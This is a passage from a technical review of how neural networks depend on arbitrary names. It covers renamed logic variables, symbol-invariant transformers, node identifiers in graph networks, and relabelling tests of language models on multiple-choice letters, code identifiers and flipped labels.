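The renaming lowered the standard transformer's score by 54 percentage points on propositional logic and 64 on temporal logic. An alpha-covariance of 10.65% means that the 120 renamed copies of a formula produced about 107 different answers on average, once the renaming was undone. The model trained on the original names produced about 30. The standard transformer's answers therefore varied with the names even without a planted regularity, although some of the differing answers may be equally correct.

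The model trained on renamed formulas had a higher alpha-covariance but a lower accuracy on temporal logic than on propositional logic. Short answers may explain this, since alpha-covariance cannot fall far when there are few possible answers.

### What caused the fall in accuracy

The random-renaming model has the same architecture as the standard one, with a separate learned vector for each variable, but its training program renames the variables at random in every pass. Random renaming recovered 97% of the lost accuracy on propositional logic and over 99% on temporal logic. The standard architecture can therefore represent a solution that works under other names, and the renamed formulas contain enough information to learn one. Without random renaming, training led to a solution that depended on the names.

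The random-embedding model uses a method that Işık and colleagues introduced. Each variable's vector has two parts. The first is learned, shared by all variables, and marks a token as a variable. The second is random and redrawn in every training pass, so the model can tell variables apart but has no fixed vector to memorise for each one. In one version, each random entry is either 1 or −1, so 32 entries allow about 4.3 billion vectors. Operators and other fixed tokens have zeros in the second part. As with the random label vectors in TAIL, the method treats all names alike only on average over the random draws, and Işık and Li point out that two draws can lead to different answers for equivalent formulas.

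The number of formulas, their logic and the test set all stayed the same, so the change of names must account for the fall in accuracy. But the renaming probably both fixed the order of the names and made some of them rare. If the order is alphabetical and skips no names, e appears in a training answer only when that answer uses all five variables, so the standard transformer would have been trained on few answers containing e. Random renaming corrects both problems, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Starting the fixed order at a random letter for each formula would separate the two effects, because every name would then be equally common.

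The experiment is like the extreme case in which every training cat has tag 1. Ordinary mathematics and code use variable names less consistently, and a few exceptions in the training set might have changed the outcome. The models were also small, with fewer than three million weights in the best symbol-invariant ones, and each learned only one logic task. A large language model is trained on far more varied uses of variable names, so the size of this fall does not predict how it would behave.

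### Training on a tenth of the formulas

With 80,000 formulas, random renaming made the answers much more consistent but did not always make them more accurate. On propositional logic, alpha-covariance rose from 53.31% to 95.06%, while accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points. On temporal logic, accuracy rose by 2.0 points. When data are scarce, the model may lack examples of different formula structures, and random renaming supplies only new combinations of names. The model must also use the examples to learn that all the names are equivalent, which may take up some of its capacity.

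The symbol-invariant transformer does not have to learn this equivalence. It was 7.2 points more accurate than the standard transformer on propositional logic and 6.0 points more accurate on temporal logic. These gains may not come from symmetry alone, because the two architectures differ in other ways. The symbol-invariant model has smaller vectors but an additional form of attention, and on propositional logic it has a wider feed-forward layer. Işık and Li tried the wider layer in a standard transformer trained on ten variables. Accuracy fell from 87.87% to 87.36%, so the wider layer is unlikely to explain the result.

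### How the symbol-invariant transformer works

A standard transformer has one vector for a and another for b. The symbol-invariant transformer has only two vectors for all variables, which we can call "this" and "other". It processes a formula in several parallel copies, called streams, with one stream for each variable. For the formula "a and not b", it works as follows:

1. The stream for a reads "this and not other", and the stream for b reads "other and not this". Operators keep their ordinary vectors in both.
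2. Each stream applies self-attention to its own copy. All streams use the same weights.
3. The model combines the streams into one shared view. At most positions it averages their states, but where a variable stands, it takes the state from that variable's own stream. Each stream then attends to the shared view.
4. Each stream passes through the same feed-forward network, and the process repeats in the next layer. The part of the model that writes the answer uses streams too, and each of them reads the stream for the same variable in the formula.
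5. To choose the next token, the model averages the streams' scores for operators and other fixed tokens. The score for a comes from the "this" score in a's stream, and the score for b from the "this" score in b's stream.

The shared view is necessary because a single stream does not distinguish between the other variables. For example, "(a and b) or c" and "(a and b) or b" both become "(this and other) or other" in the stream for a. At the positions of b and c, the shared view contains states from those variables' own streams, which distinguish the two formulas.

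Swapping a and b in the original formula shows why the output follows any renaming. The formula becomes "b and not a", so the stream for b now receives "this and not other", the same input the stream for a received before. Because the streams use the same weights, the stream for b computes the same numbers the stream for a did. The averages don't depend on the order of the streams, so the shared view is unchanged. The score for a therefore becomes the score for b, as equivariance requires. The same argument applies to each later token of the answer, because the names in the answer so far have also been swapped.

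This guarantee holds for any weights, even random ones, so the alpha-covariance of 100% confirms that the program works as designed but is not evidence that the model learned logic. The altered versions that Işık and Li tested all satisfy the guarantee, but their accuracy on propositional formulas with up to ten variables ranged from 26.91% to 95.05%. The best version's accuracy fell to 28.51% when the answer's streams attended to the formula's shared view instead of to their matching streams. This change removed the information about which variable in the formula each of the answer's streams corresponded to.

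Removing the shared view from all layers also greatly reduced accuracy. On propositional formulas with five variables, accuracy fell from 97.94% to 91.47%, below the 95.57% of a standard transformer trained on the original names. With ten variables, it fell from 97.63% to 69.97%. Accuracy on temporal logic fell less, from 96.53% to 91.34% with ten variables. Işık and Li suggest that the propositional formulas depend more on relations between variables because they include operators such as "exclusive or". A model that treats all names alike can therefore still perform worse than a standard transformer if it cannot compare the variables with one another.

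The ten-variable results also show that the model can handle more variables than the maximum of five it saw in training. It adds a stream for each new variable and uses the same weights, although each stream requires more computation. A standard transformer trained on formulas with ten variables reached only 87.87% on the propositional task. However, the symbol-invariant model can't introduce a new variable in its answer, because it creates streams only for variables in the input. This does not matter for these two tasks, but it would for a proof or a program that needs a new name.

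Işık and Li also converted trained standard transformers into symbol-invariant ones. They used the learned vector for a as "this" and the vector for b as "other", kept the remaining weights, and trained the result for a few more passes through the data. This works directly only for the version without a shared view, which needs no additional weights. After five passes, the converted model was 90.55% accurate on five-variable propositional formulas, compared with 91.47% for the same version trained from scratch. The conversion made the model exactly symmetric but lowered its accuracy relative to the original transformer by 5 percentage points on these formulas and 2.8 points on temporal logic.

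### Why graph networks use node identifiers

Unlike the variables in a formula, the nodes of a graph often have no names, and researchers sometimes add them to make a network more powerful. In each layer, a message-passing graph network updates every node's state by combining it with messages from the node's neighbours. Two nodes that start with identical states and keep receiving the same messages therefore continue to have identical states.

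Suppose one graph is a hexagon and another is two separate triangles, and the nodes have no features. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so a message-passing network gives all twelve nodes the same state in every layer and cannot distinguish the nodes in the triangles from those in the hexagon.

Unique node identifiers (IDs) solve this problem. Each node's ID is a unit vector perpendicular to all the others. In the first layer, each node adds up its neighbours' IDs. In the second, it takes the dot product of its sum with each neighbour's sum, which counts the neighbours that the two nodes share. In a triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3, nodes 1 and 2 share node 3 as a neighbour. In the hexagon, adjacent nodes share no neighbours. The third layer only has to check whether any count is above zero.

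Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, use a more general version of this construction to prove that a three-layer network can detect triangles without its output depending on the choice of IDs. The sums in the first layer depend on the IDs, and the paper proves that some dependence inside the network is necessary. If every layer had to give the same output whatever the IDs, the network would be no more powerful than one without IDs, because the first layer would already have discarded the information they carry. The separate streams in the symbol-invariant transformer similarly keep variables distinct until the output.

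An earlier paper, *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues, 2024), shows that a program can compute any ID-invariant function using only yes-or-no answers to the question "are these the same node?". The proof replaces the IDs in a program with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, in the order in which the program first reaches the nodes. To recognise a node it has reached before, the program compares it with the nodes already on its list. Since the function gives the same output for every choice of IDs, the replacement does not change the result. An ID-invariant function is therefore a relational rule in the sense used for the cat-and-dog problem.

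### Measuring dependence on node identifiers

A common method assigns random IDs and redraws them throughout training. The IDs then carry no information about the correct answer, so by the averaging theorem, averaging a network's predictions over all possible IDs cannot raise its expected loss. One might therefore expect a well-trained network to be nearly invariant to the choice of IDs.

In 2025, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested this with an invariance ratio, the fraction of random ID assignments for which a network gives its most common prediction on an input. They estimated it from 10,000 assignments per example. For a yes-or-no answer, the ratio ranges from 0.5 to 1. Alpha-covariance does not distinguish a network that gives the same answer to 119 of 120 copies from one that splits its answers 60 to 60, but the invariance ratio is 0.992 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

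They trained three kinds of graph network on four datasets of scientific papers and molecules, with new random IDs in every pass through the data. In most cases, the ratio started high and fell over 500 passes. A network that ignores the IDs also has a ratio of 1, so the high starting value does not mean that the networks used them well. The later fall suggests that the networks began to use the IDs in a way that made their predictions depend on the random values.

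In a further test, a transformer-based graph network had a ratio of 0.79 on the training molecules when predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV. Its ratio was 0.50 when predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier, so the random IDs affected its answers as much as a coin toss would. ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 50 being chance. On the blood-brain barrier task, the network scored 55.4 with random IDs and 60.9 without them.

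The theorem compares functions by their expected loss and does not cover how gradient descent arrives at one of them, so it cannot explain why training produced these networks. One possible explanation is that each update fits accidental patterns in the latest IDs, and new draws don't fully undo this. Even a network that is invariant on the training graphs may not be invariant on others. In 2024, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues constructed a function that ignores the IDs on one set of graphs and adds them up on all others.

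### Adding a penalty for dependence on identifiers

Both papers by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues add a penalty that compares the network's results for two random sets of IDs. In the 2025 version, the training loss is

L = L_task + ‖H₁ − H₂‖² / (n·d),

where L_task is the ordinary loss, H₁ and H₂ are the final-layer states of the n nodes under the two sets, and d is the length of each state. The penalty applies only to the last layer, so earlier layers remain free to use the IDs.

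The triangle task tests whether a network uses the IDs, not only whether it is invariant to them. The networks were trained on 100 artificial graphs of 100 nodes each to identify which nodes belonged to a triangle. The table lists accuracy first on new graphs of the same kind, then on denser graphs.

| Network | No IDs | Random IDs | Random IDs with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphConv | 75.4% / 53.7% | 74.9% / 57.0% | 88.5% / 78.2% |
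| GIN | 76.1% / 56.3% | 72.2% / 55.0% | 91.0% / 71.2% |
| GAT | 75.0% / 56.1% | 71.2% / 58.9% | 89.7% / 79.3% |

With random IDs alone, GraphConv had a high invariance ratio of 0.93 on test graphs, but its accuracy on new graphs of the same kind was no better than without IDs. In 2024, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues concluded that it had mostly failed to use them. With the penalty, the ratio rose to 1.00 and accuracy rose by more than 13 percentage points. The penalty could have led the network to ignore the IDs completely, but the higher accuracy shows that it found a useful and invariant solution.

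In the 2024 experiments, the network without the penalty also received two sets of IDs in each training step, so the second set does not explain the improvement. The two papers report identical GraphConv accuracies on this task, so they should count as one result for that network.

The 2024 paper also tested whether networks could tell apart the two graphs in each of 400 pairs. The penalty raised GraphConv's score from 161 pairs to 226. Most of the gain came from regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. GraphConv distinguished 100 of these 140 pairs, up from 50. On the 100 hardest pairs, its score rose only from 0 to 1. In another test with 600 pairs, networks reached almost 100% accuracy with or without the penalty, but those trained with it got there sooner. Random IDs can therefore be enough for some tasks without the penalty if training lasts long enough.

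On six real datasets and five kinds of network, the penalty improved on plain random IDs in all 30 combinations and on networks without IDs in 23. For predicting HIV inhibition with GAT, the ROC-AUC was 72.6 without IDs, 54.5 with random IDs and 76.6 with the penalty. With GraphConv, the figures were 70.3, 56.4 and 68.6, so the penalty recovered most of the loss, but the network still did better without IDs. Many of the other gains over networks without IDs are small compared with the variation among the three random seeds. The evidence that the penalty reduces the harm from random IDs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that real tasks benefit from IDs.

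### Hidden digits in sums and products

Xu studied a different kind of shortcut, in which a model gets the right answer from wrong intermediate steps. A small neural network reads two pictures of handwritten digits, and a fixed rule adds or multiplies its readings. Training supplies only the correct sum or product. If the network reads a 4 and a 5 as a 2 and a 7, the sum is still 9.

The symmetry here concerns hidden concepts, the digits that the network assigns to the pictures. In the cat-and-dog problem, the names are visible in the input and the answer, so a tester can change them there. To find Xu's shortcuts, a tester has to look inside the system and compare the digits the network assigns with the true digits.

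The network gives each picture a probability for every digit. The training loss uses the total probability of all digit pairs that produce the correct answer y:

P(Y = y) = Σ p₁(c₁)p₂(c₂), summed over all pairs (c₁, c₂) with the answer y.

It does not directly reward choosing the true pair over another pair in this sum. Xu trained ten networks on sums and ten on products, each with 6,000 random pairs of pictures, and tested each on 2,000 new pairs.

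For sums, none of the 20,000 evaluations had a correct answer based on wrong digits. The networks read both digits correctly in 19,353 cases and gave a wrong sum in the other 647. For products, 94 correct answers were based on wrong digits. The true product was 0 in all of them, and they made up 2.5% of the 3,800 evaluations with that product. Another 48 sums and products had more than one possible digit pair, but none of them had correct answers based on wrong digits, although the rules permitted it.

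Zero is special because one correct digit is enough. The probability of a product of 0 is

P(Y = 0) = 1 − (1 − p₁(0))(1 − p₂(0)).

If the network gives the first picture a 99% probability of being 0, the probability that the product is 0 is at least 99% whatever the second picture shows, so the loss does little to correct a misreading of the second picture. The network can then read "0 × 1" as "0 × 3" and still get the right answer. For any other product, and for any sum, changing one digit changes the answer, so a misreading gives the right answer only if a second error compensates for it.

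To check this explanation, Xu changed the multiplication rule so that 7 had the role of 0. All 33 shortcuts then occurred where the correct answer was 7. Xu also estimated that each network would produce 6.2 shortcuts if it made its usual reading errors independently on the two pictures. The observed average was 9.4, so ordinary misreadings that happen not to affect the answer would account for about two thirds of the shortcuts. The rest suggest that training on products left additional errors uncorrected, although misreadings that depend on the particular pair could also contribute.

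When Xu used a separate network for each of the two positions, one of 20,000 evaluations did show a shortcut on a sum, with "2 + 7" read as "7 + 2". Shortcuts on products again occurred only when the product was 0, in 101 cases.

This is limited evidence that training can avoid a permitted identity shortcut, because the alternative readings of the digits work only for individual problems. No fixed exchange of digits preserves all sums. A network that always swapped 3 and 5, for example, would get 3 + 4 wrong. The rest of the training set therefore penalises a systematic misreading, whereas a training set in which every cat has tag 1 never penalises the fixed assignment.

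Another of Xu's experiments comes closer to that situation. The network had to decide whether two objects matched in colour, shape and material, and training supplied only the yes-or-no answer. A network that always exchanged the two colours would be right every time, so it could not learn from the data which colour was which. In 10,154 of 15,000 tests on matching objects, a network that used the same weights for both objects gave the correct answer but got at least one attribute wrong. Xu had deliberately made the inputs noisy, which also caused errors, so the count does not show how many errors came from a consistent exchange of names.

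## Relabelling tests of trained language and tabular models

In the experiments on few-shot learning and logic, researchers could choose which names occurred with which answers during training. Users of a large language model usually can't, and they rarely know what its training data contained. They can still rename the labels in a problem, run the model again, undo the renaming in its answer and compare it with the original answer. This shows whether the answers differ, but it is harder to work out why.

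Accuracy can fall after renaming for reasons other than an identity shortcut. The new names may be rare strings that the model handles badly, or the old names may have carried useful meaning, as "total_price" does in a program. A model that samples its output at random may also give different answers to the same text. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised "C" as the answer to a particular question, which is an identity shortcut but is little evidence of how the model handles new questions.

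Several control runs help to separate these causes:

| What the tester runs | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The unchanged problem, several times | Variation that has nothing to do with names |
| The problem with its own names permuted at random | Dependence on which name goes where, without unfamiliar tokens |
| The problem with other common names | Whether the effect is limited to the original names |
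| The problem with neutral placeholders, such as var0 and var1 | The effect of removing the names' meaning |
| The problem with random strings | The added effect of unfamiliar tokens |

Suppose a model changes 8% of its answers when the tester repeats the original questions and 10% when the tester renames the labels. Renaming then adds only about 2 percentage points to the existing variation.

Permuting a problem's own names works best when the names have no meaning, as with the variables a, b and c. If a program uses the names "price" and "count", swapping them makes both misleading, so a model may do worse than it would with meaningless placeholders. When names are meaningful, the tester needs to try both swapped names and placeholders to distinguish the effect of a false clue from the loss of a helpful one.

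### Class order in TabPFN

TabPFN avoids most of these problems. Its class numbers have no meaning, and permuting them introduces no new numbers. The model makes each prediction in a single pass without sampling text, and its training data come from a known program that generates artificial tables.

Arbel and colleagues gave TabPFN nine labelled points on a square grid, each in a class of its own, and asked it to classify 900 other points. They repeated this with three different numberings of the classes. The labelled points did not move, but the regions TabPFN assigned to them changed substantially.

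They also retrained TabPFN on artificial datasets, following its original training procedure, and measured how often permuting the classes changed a prediction once they had undone the permutation. This error rate was higher with more classes. It fell slowly during training, but the model was still not close to equivariant when training ended.

If the data generator treats all classes alike, as Arbel and colleagues assume, the class numbers contain no regularity that TabPFN could use. The averaging theorem then implies that its remaining dependence on class order can't lower its expected loss. TabPFN has therefore learned a symmetry imperfectly, rather than learned a shortcut that improved its training loss. The dependence also seems to make little difference to accuracy on real data. Across 30 datasets, TabPFN had an average ROC-AUC of 89.1, compared with 89.3 for the redesigned, exactly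 equivariant model, and the two were statistically tied.

TabPFNv2, released in 2025, uses attention over both rows and columns, so the order of the feature columns does not affect its predictions. Arbel and colleagues treat feature order and class order as separate issues. They measured class-order errors only for the original design, so their results do not show whether TabPFNv2 has the same defect.

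### Answer letters in multiple-choice questions

Researchers often test language models with multiple-choice questions, where the letters A to D are only names for the options. An early study by Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that models prefer certain letters regardless of the content. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, the study showed that this preference was stronger than the preference for particular positions in the list.

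*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) explains how the two preferences could arise. A model may favour the token "A" because it is more common in English text than "D", or it may favour the last option because it read that option most recently. In the benchmark, each correct answer appeared in all four places in turn, and some models avoided D. But D was always the last option, so this test can't show whether the models were avoiding the label or the position.

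The distinction matters because only a preference for letters is an identity shortcut. Suppose one model always answers A and another always picks the first option. When the letters are in alphabetical order, both answer A. If the tester relabels the options D, C, B and A from top to bottom without moving them, the first model still answers A, while the second answers D. The second model follows the relabelling correctly, even though it ignores the question.

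*GYROval* also cites a test of 43 models in which a preference for A persisted when the options were in random order. If the letters stayed in alphabetical order, A still always came first, so this result also doesn't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position.

Models that write quiz questions provide some evidence that letter and position preferences are separate. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models most often made A the correct answer, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to choose B. When the prompt asked for four answers without letters, the models put the correct answer first more often than they had with letters. The letters had therefore been counteracting a preference for the first position. This may not hold when models answer questions.

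The preferred option also varies between models. In tests of older models, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. A test that always puts the correct answer in the same place would therefore raise some models' scores and lower others'.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and calculated the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy in these four runs. The table gives this difference in percentage points for five of their eight models. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first, with or without five solved examples in the prompt.

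| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less sensitive to the position of the answer. The smallest model is clearly the most sensitive, but sensitivity does not fall steadily with size among the others. Qwen3-32B had the lowest average gap of all eight models, at 3.8 points, compared with 6.6 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2.

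The solved examples in the prompt can make a model prefer certain letters if those letters are correct more often than others. Li and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the larger gaps of some models, including the 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B. A model that picks up this pattern is relying on a letter's identity, but because of its prompt rather than its training data.

Step-by-step reasoning usually reduced the gap, although GPT-5.2 was an exception. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a weaker preference. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers and chooses A whenever it doesn't know. It scores 100% when A is always correct and 90% when another letter is always correct, so the gap is 10 points. If reasoning lets it solve 97% of the questions, the gap falls to 3 points, even though the model still chooses A whenever it doesn't know. Measuring the gap only on questions that a model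 can't solve would measure the preference more directly.

The English results also don't hold in all languages. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages tested. Each translated test used 1,425 questions, so gaps of a few points may be partly due to chance. A model with 80% accuracy and no preference would show an average gap of about 2.2 points if its errors in the four runs were independent, and less if it tended to miss the same questions in each run.

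According to Li and colleagues, models that reason at length before answering are nearly immune to the problem. For multiple-choice questions, their evidence comes from two models by one developer. Thinking mode reduced the gap in DeepSeek-V3.2, but the gap in DeepSeek-V4 was already small without it. All these tests moved the letter and the position together, so they limit how large the combined effect could be but don't show how much of it is an identity shortcut.

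### Renamed identifiers in code

Consistently renaming a program's local variables usually leaves its behaviour unchanged. Işık and Li cite several studies in which language models did worse after such changes. In one, Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested models on Python code with swapped identifiers and reported that larger models failed more. In another, Le and colleagues (2025) examined what models still understand about code when its names are removed.

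Işık and Li also cite Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2026), who found that performance fell by up to 70% when they altered programs without changing their behaviour. Renaming variables was only one of the alterations, so this figure does not measure the effect of renaming alone.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, compared replacing a program's local names with neutral placeholders, such as func0 and var0, to replacing them with misleading names from an unrelated program. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct description of the code and a description of the unrelated program, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

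| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Replacing the names with neutral ones had almost no effect on the last three models' accuracy. These models could identify the right description from the rest of the code, but misleading names still led them to the wrong one in more than a fifth of cases. Unfamiliarity and lost meaning can't explain this fall in accuracy, since the neutral names were also unfamiliar and meaningless.

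The result also depends on the format of the question. When GPT-4o-mini was given only one description and had to classify it as matching the code or not, neutral names lowered its accuracy from 88.3% to 79.7%. It still rejected every wrong description, but it accepted only 59% of the correct ones, down from 77%. The neutral names seem to have raised the model's threshold for accepting a match without making it worse at distinguishing correct descriptions from wrong ones.

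Neutral names also did little harm when the models had to complete a program. The change in the share of working solutions ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.2. Misleading names lowered the share by 11 to 29 points.

Shen and colleagues then looked for a task in which names should not matter. They selected 317 variables whose type, such as a list or a number, was clear from the surrounding code, and asked three models to identify the type. Giving the variable a neutral or misleading name changed accuracy by at most about 3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This suggests that models rely less on names when other evidence makes the answer clear. But the effect may also have been smaller because this test changed only one name in each program, while the other tests changed all eligible local names.

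Their study also shows why a renaming test needs a control for the other changes it makes to the code. To rename functions defined outside a piece of code, Shen and colleagues had to insert extra lines. Inserting similar but useless lines without renaming anything lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching descriptions from 78.3% to 64.0%, while the other three models lost less than one point. Without this control, a tester would have blamed the new names for much of GPT-3.5-turbo's drop in accuracy on the renamed code.

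The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) gives some evidence about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was asked to restore readable code from a deliberately obscured version. When the obscured code contained wrong but plausible names, the model kept them. It may still have understood what the code did, since a program can be correct even if its names are badly chosen.

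The same paper cites an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to permuting the original names. They found that shuffled or misleading names harmed older code models more than random strings did, so unfamiliar tokens can't be the whole explanation. But shuffling meaningful names also makes them misleading, so the experiment can't show whether the models depended on the identity of names that carry no meaning.

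### Renumbered nodes in graph problems

A language model can read a graph as a list of numbered nodes and the edges between them. The numbers are only names, so renumbering the nodes should change only the node numbers in the answer. Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026), in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, tested this on G1-7B, a language model trained by other researchers to solve graph problems. Its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on the renumbered graphs.

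However, the test also shuffled the order of the edges in the list. Suppose the edges are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the task is to find the shortest path from 1 to 4. A model can get the right answer by counting upwards, an identity shortcut that fails after renumbering. It can also read the edges from left to right without treating any number as special. That method still works after renumbering but fails if the list is reordered to 3–4, 1–2, 2–3. The 15-point fall could come from either change or both.

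Two further runs would separate these causes. One would shuffle the edges but keep the original node numbers, and the other would renumber the nodes but keep the edges in their original order. If only the second run lowered accuracy, the renumbering would be the cause.

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also tested their own model, GREG, whose accuracy held up on the renumbered graphs. GREG receives the node names as text, but it gets the connections between nodes from a separate graph network instead of reading a list of edges. Shuffling the edge list therefore can't affect GREG, so the comparison with G1-7B doesn't isolate the effect of renumbering.

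Another test replaced the node numbers with hexadecimal strings, which mix digits with letters from a to f. Both models did much worse, although GREG kept more of its accuracy. Neither model had seen such names in its graph training, so the drop may be due more to unfamiliar tokens than to dependence on the original numbers. Testing familiar replacements, such as common first names or a different range of numbers, would help distinguish these explanations.

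### Correct but inconsistent answers from GPT-5.2

A model can solve logical formulas accurately but answer inconsistently when their variables are renamed. Işık and Li gave GPT-5.2 four solved examples and asked it to find values that make a formula true. It solved 99.73% of the propositional formulas, but its alpha-covariance, a measure of consistency under renaming, was 42.97% with three variables, 29.87% with four and 1.03% with five. They calculated these scores from 100 formulas and all their renamed copies.

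A five-variable formula has 120 renamed copies, so a score of 1.03% means GPT-5.2 gave about 119 different answers on average. Many of these answers can be correct, because a formula can have several solutions and the task lets the model leave some variables out. Almost all of GPT-5.2's answers on the test set were correct, but only 25.60% were identical to the reference answers.

Having several correct solutions to choose from is unlikely to explain the 119 different answers. Each of the five variables can be true, false or absent, so there are at most 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and many of them don't satisfy the formula. Even a model that chose at random from all 243 would produce only about 95 different answers in 120 attempts.

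The order in which the model lists the variables is a more likely explanation. Işık and Li write each solution as a sequence, such as "a1b0" for a true and b false, and their formula for alpha-covariance counts distinct answers. If the formula compares sequences as written, it counts "a1b0" and "b0a1" as different answers even though they mean the same thing.

Suppose a model always finds the same solution but lists the variables alphabetically. If the tester swaps a formula's two variables, a and b, the model still lists a first, so b comes first after the tester undoes the swap. With five variables, the 120 renamings produce 120 different orders, so the model's alpha-covariance is zero even though its solution never changes. GPT-5.2's score of 1.03% is close to the score this model would get.

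Alphabetical order explains less of the result for shorter formulas. If the model listed only the variables in the formula, alphabetical order alone would give an alpha-covariance of about 92% with three variables and 81% with four. GPT-5.2 scored much lower, so its solutions probably varied as well, unless it gave values to variables that the formula did not contain.

Random sampling may also have caused some of this variation, and Işık and Li's main results do not include repeated runs on unchanged formulas. The low score therefore does not show that GPT-5.2 relies on an identity shortcut or that renaming makes its answers wrong.

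GPT-5.2 was less accurate on temporal logic than on propositional logic, but much more consistent. It solved 86.83% of the temporal logic problems, and its alpha-covariance with five variables was 77.56%. A tester who wants to know whether names cause errors should check how often each model solves the renamed copies, as well as how often its answers agree.

### Flipped labels

Many labels, unlike answer letters and logical variables, have a meaning of their own. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested what happens when the examples in a prompt contradict a label's usual meaning. They gave language models film reviews in which "negative" marked the favourable reviews and "positive" the unfavourable ones. A model that follows the examples should label a new review the same way.

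A model can reasonably start with the usual meaning of the labels. Suppose that only 1% of prompts use flipped labels and that, under either meaning, 10% of examples are mislabelled. Each example with a flipped label multiplies the odds in favour of the flipped meaning by 9, so its probability rises from 1% to 8% after one such example, 45% after two and 88% after three. A model that updated its probabilities in this way would abandon the usual meaning after a few consistent examples.

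Kossen and colleagues tested models from the Llama and Falcon families and found that they learned flipped labels to some extent, with many scoring well above chance. But the models' predictions remained less certain than with the usual labels, even when the prompt held as many examples as it could fit. For Llama 2 70B, this was true on all nine tasks. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but made no difference once there were enough examples. An initial preference for the usual labels was reasonable, but the lasting uncertainty is harder to justify when all the examples agree.

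These results partly contradict Wei and colleagues (2023), who concluded that large models can override the labels' usual meanings and that small models do not change their predictions when the labels in the examples are flipped. Kossen and colleagues found that small models also responded to the examples and that large models did not fully overcome their initial preference. None of the models Kossen and colleagues tested had been trained with human feedback, so the results may not apply to current chat models.

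Replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary ones removes information about the task, so scores should fall even for a model that treats all the arbitrary labels alike. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 27 classification datasets. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.48 with the usual labels and 0.40 with randomly assigned numbers. The numbers were familiar tokens but gave no clue to the task, so the model had to learn their meaning from eight examples.

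### Evidence that models can treat names alike

Kossen and colleagues also replaced "negative" and "positive" with A and B, and then with B and A. The models they examined learned both assignments about equally well, more slowly than the usual labels but faster than the flipped ones. One would expect this if the models strongly favoured the usual word labels, had little preference for either letter assignment, and could learn from the examples what each letter stood for.

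Another of their experiments used private messages between two of the paper's authors. Given some messages labelled with their authors, nearly all the models identified who wrote a new message more often than chance. The messages had never been public, so the models could not have memorised each author's style and must have learned the connection between style and label from the prompt.

These results show that language models can use relations between labels and examples, but not how they do it. A network could treat A and B alike because it has a general matching mechanism, or because it has separately learned to handle each letter equally well. The two possibilities would lead to different results with labels that the model has rarely seen.

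There is some evidence that language models contain a general mechanism for comparing or copying tokens, regardless of which tokens they are. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found identity-like weights in some of GPT-2's attention heads, which would let those heads do this. Induction heads can also apply the same copying operation to many different tokens.

Finding such heads in a model does not show that it uses them for a particular answer. In the small transformer that Singh and colleagues studied, a circuit that first copied labels from the context later relied on memorised ones. To show that a language model answers by a mechanism that does not depend on the names, researchers would need to find the heads that carry the answer, check that the same heads do so after renaming, and confirm that disabling them lowers accuracy under every set of names.

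## Comparing remedies: random renaming, averaging and built-in symmetry

A relabelling test can show that a model's answers depend on names without showing why. Remedies can help show why, because they change what a model can learn from names. Suppose a network fails when a user swaps the tags for cats and dogs, but the same network passes once its training program assigns the tags at random. The fixed tags must then have caused the failure. Işık and Li's experiment with renamed formulas comes close to this case, since random renaming recovered nearly all the lost accuracy without changing the architecture.

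Many remedies change more than the network's access to names. A symmetric architecture may also have a different size, do more computation or need different training settings, and any of these could explain a higher score. If a network is still inaccurate after a remedy removes its access to names, it may still have used a shortcut before, because removing the shortcut does not guarantee that the network will learn the relational rule.

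The four main methods differ in what they guarantee and what they cost:

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
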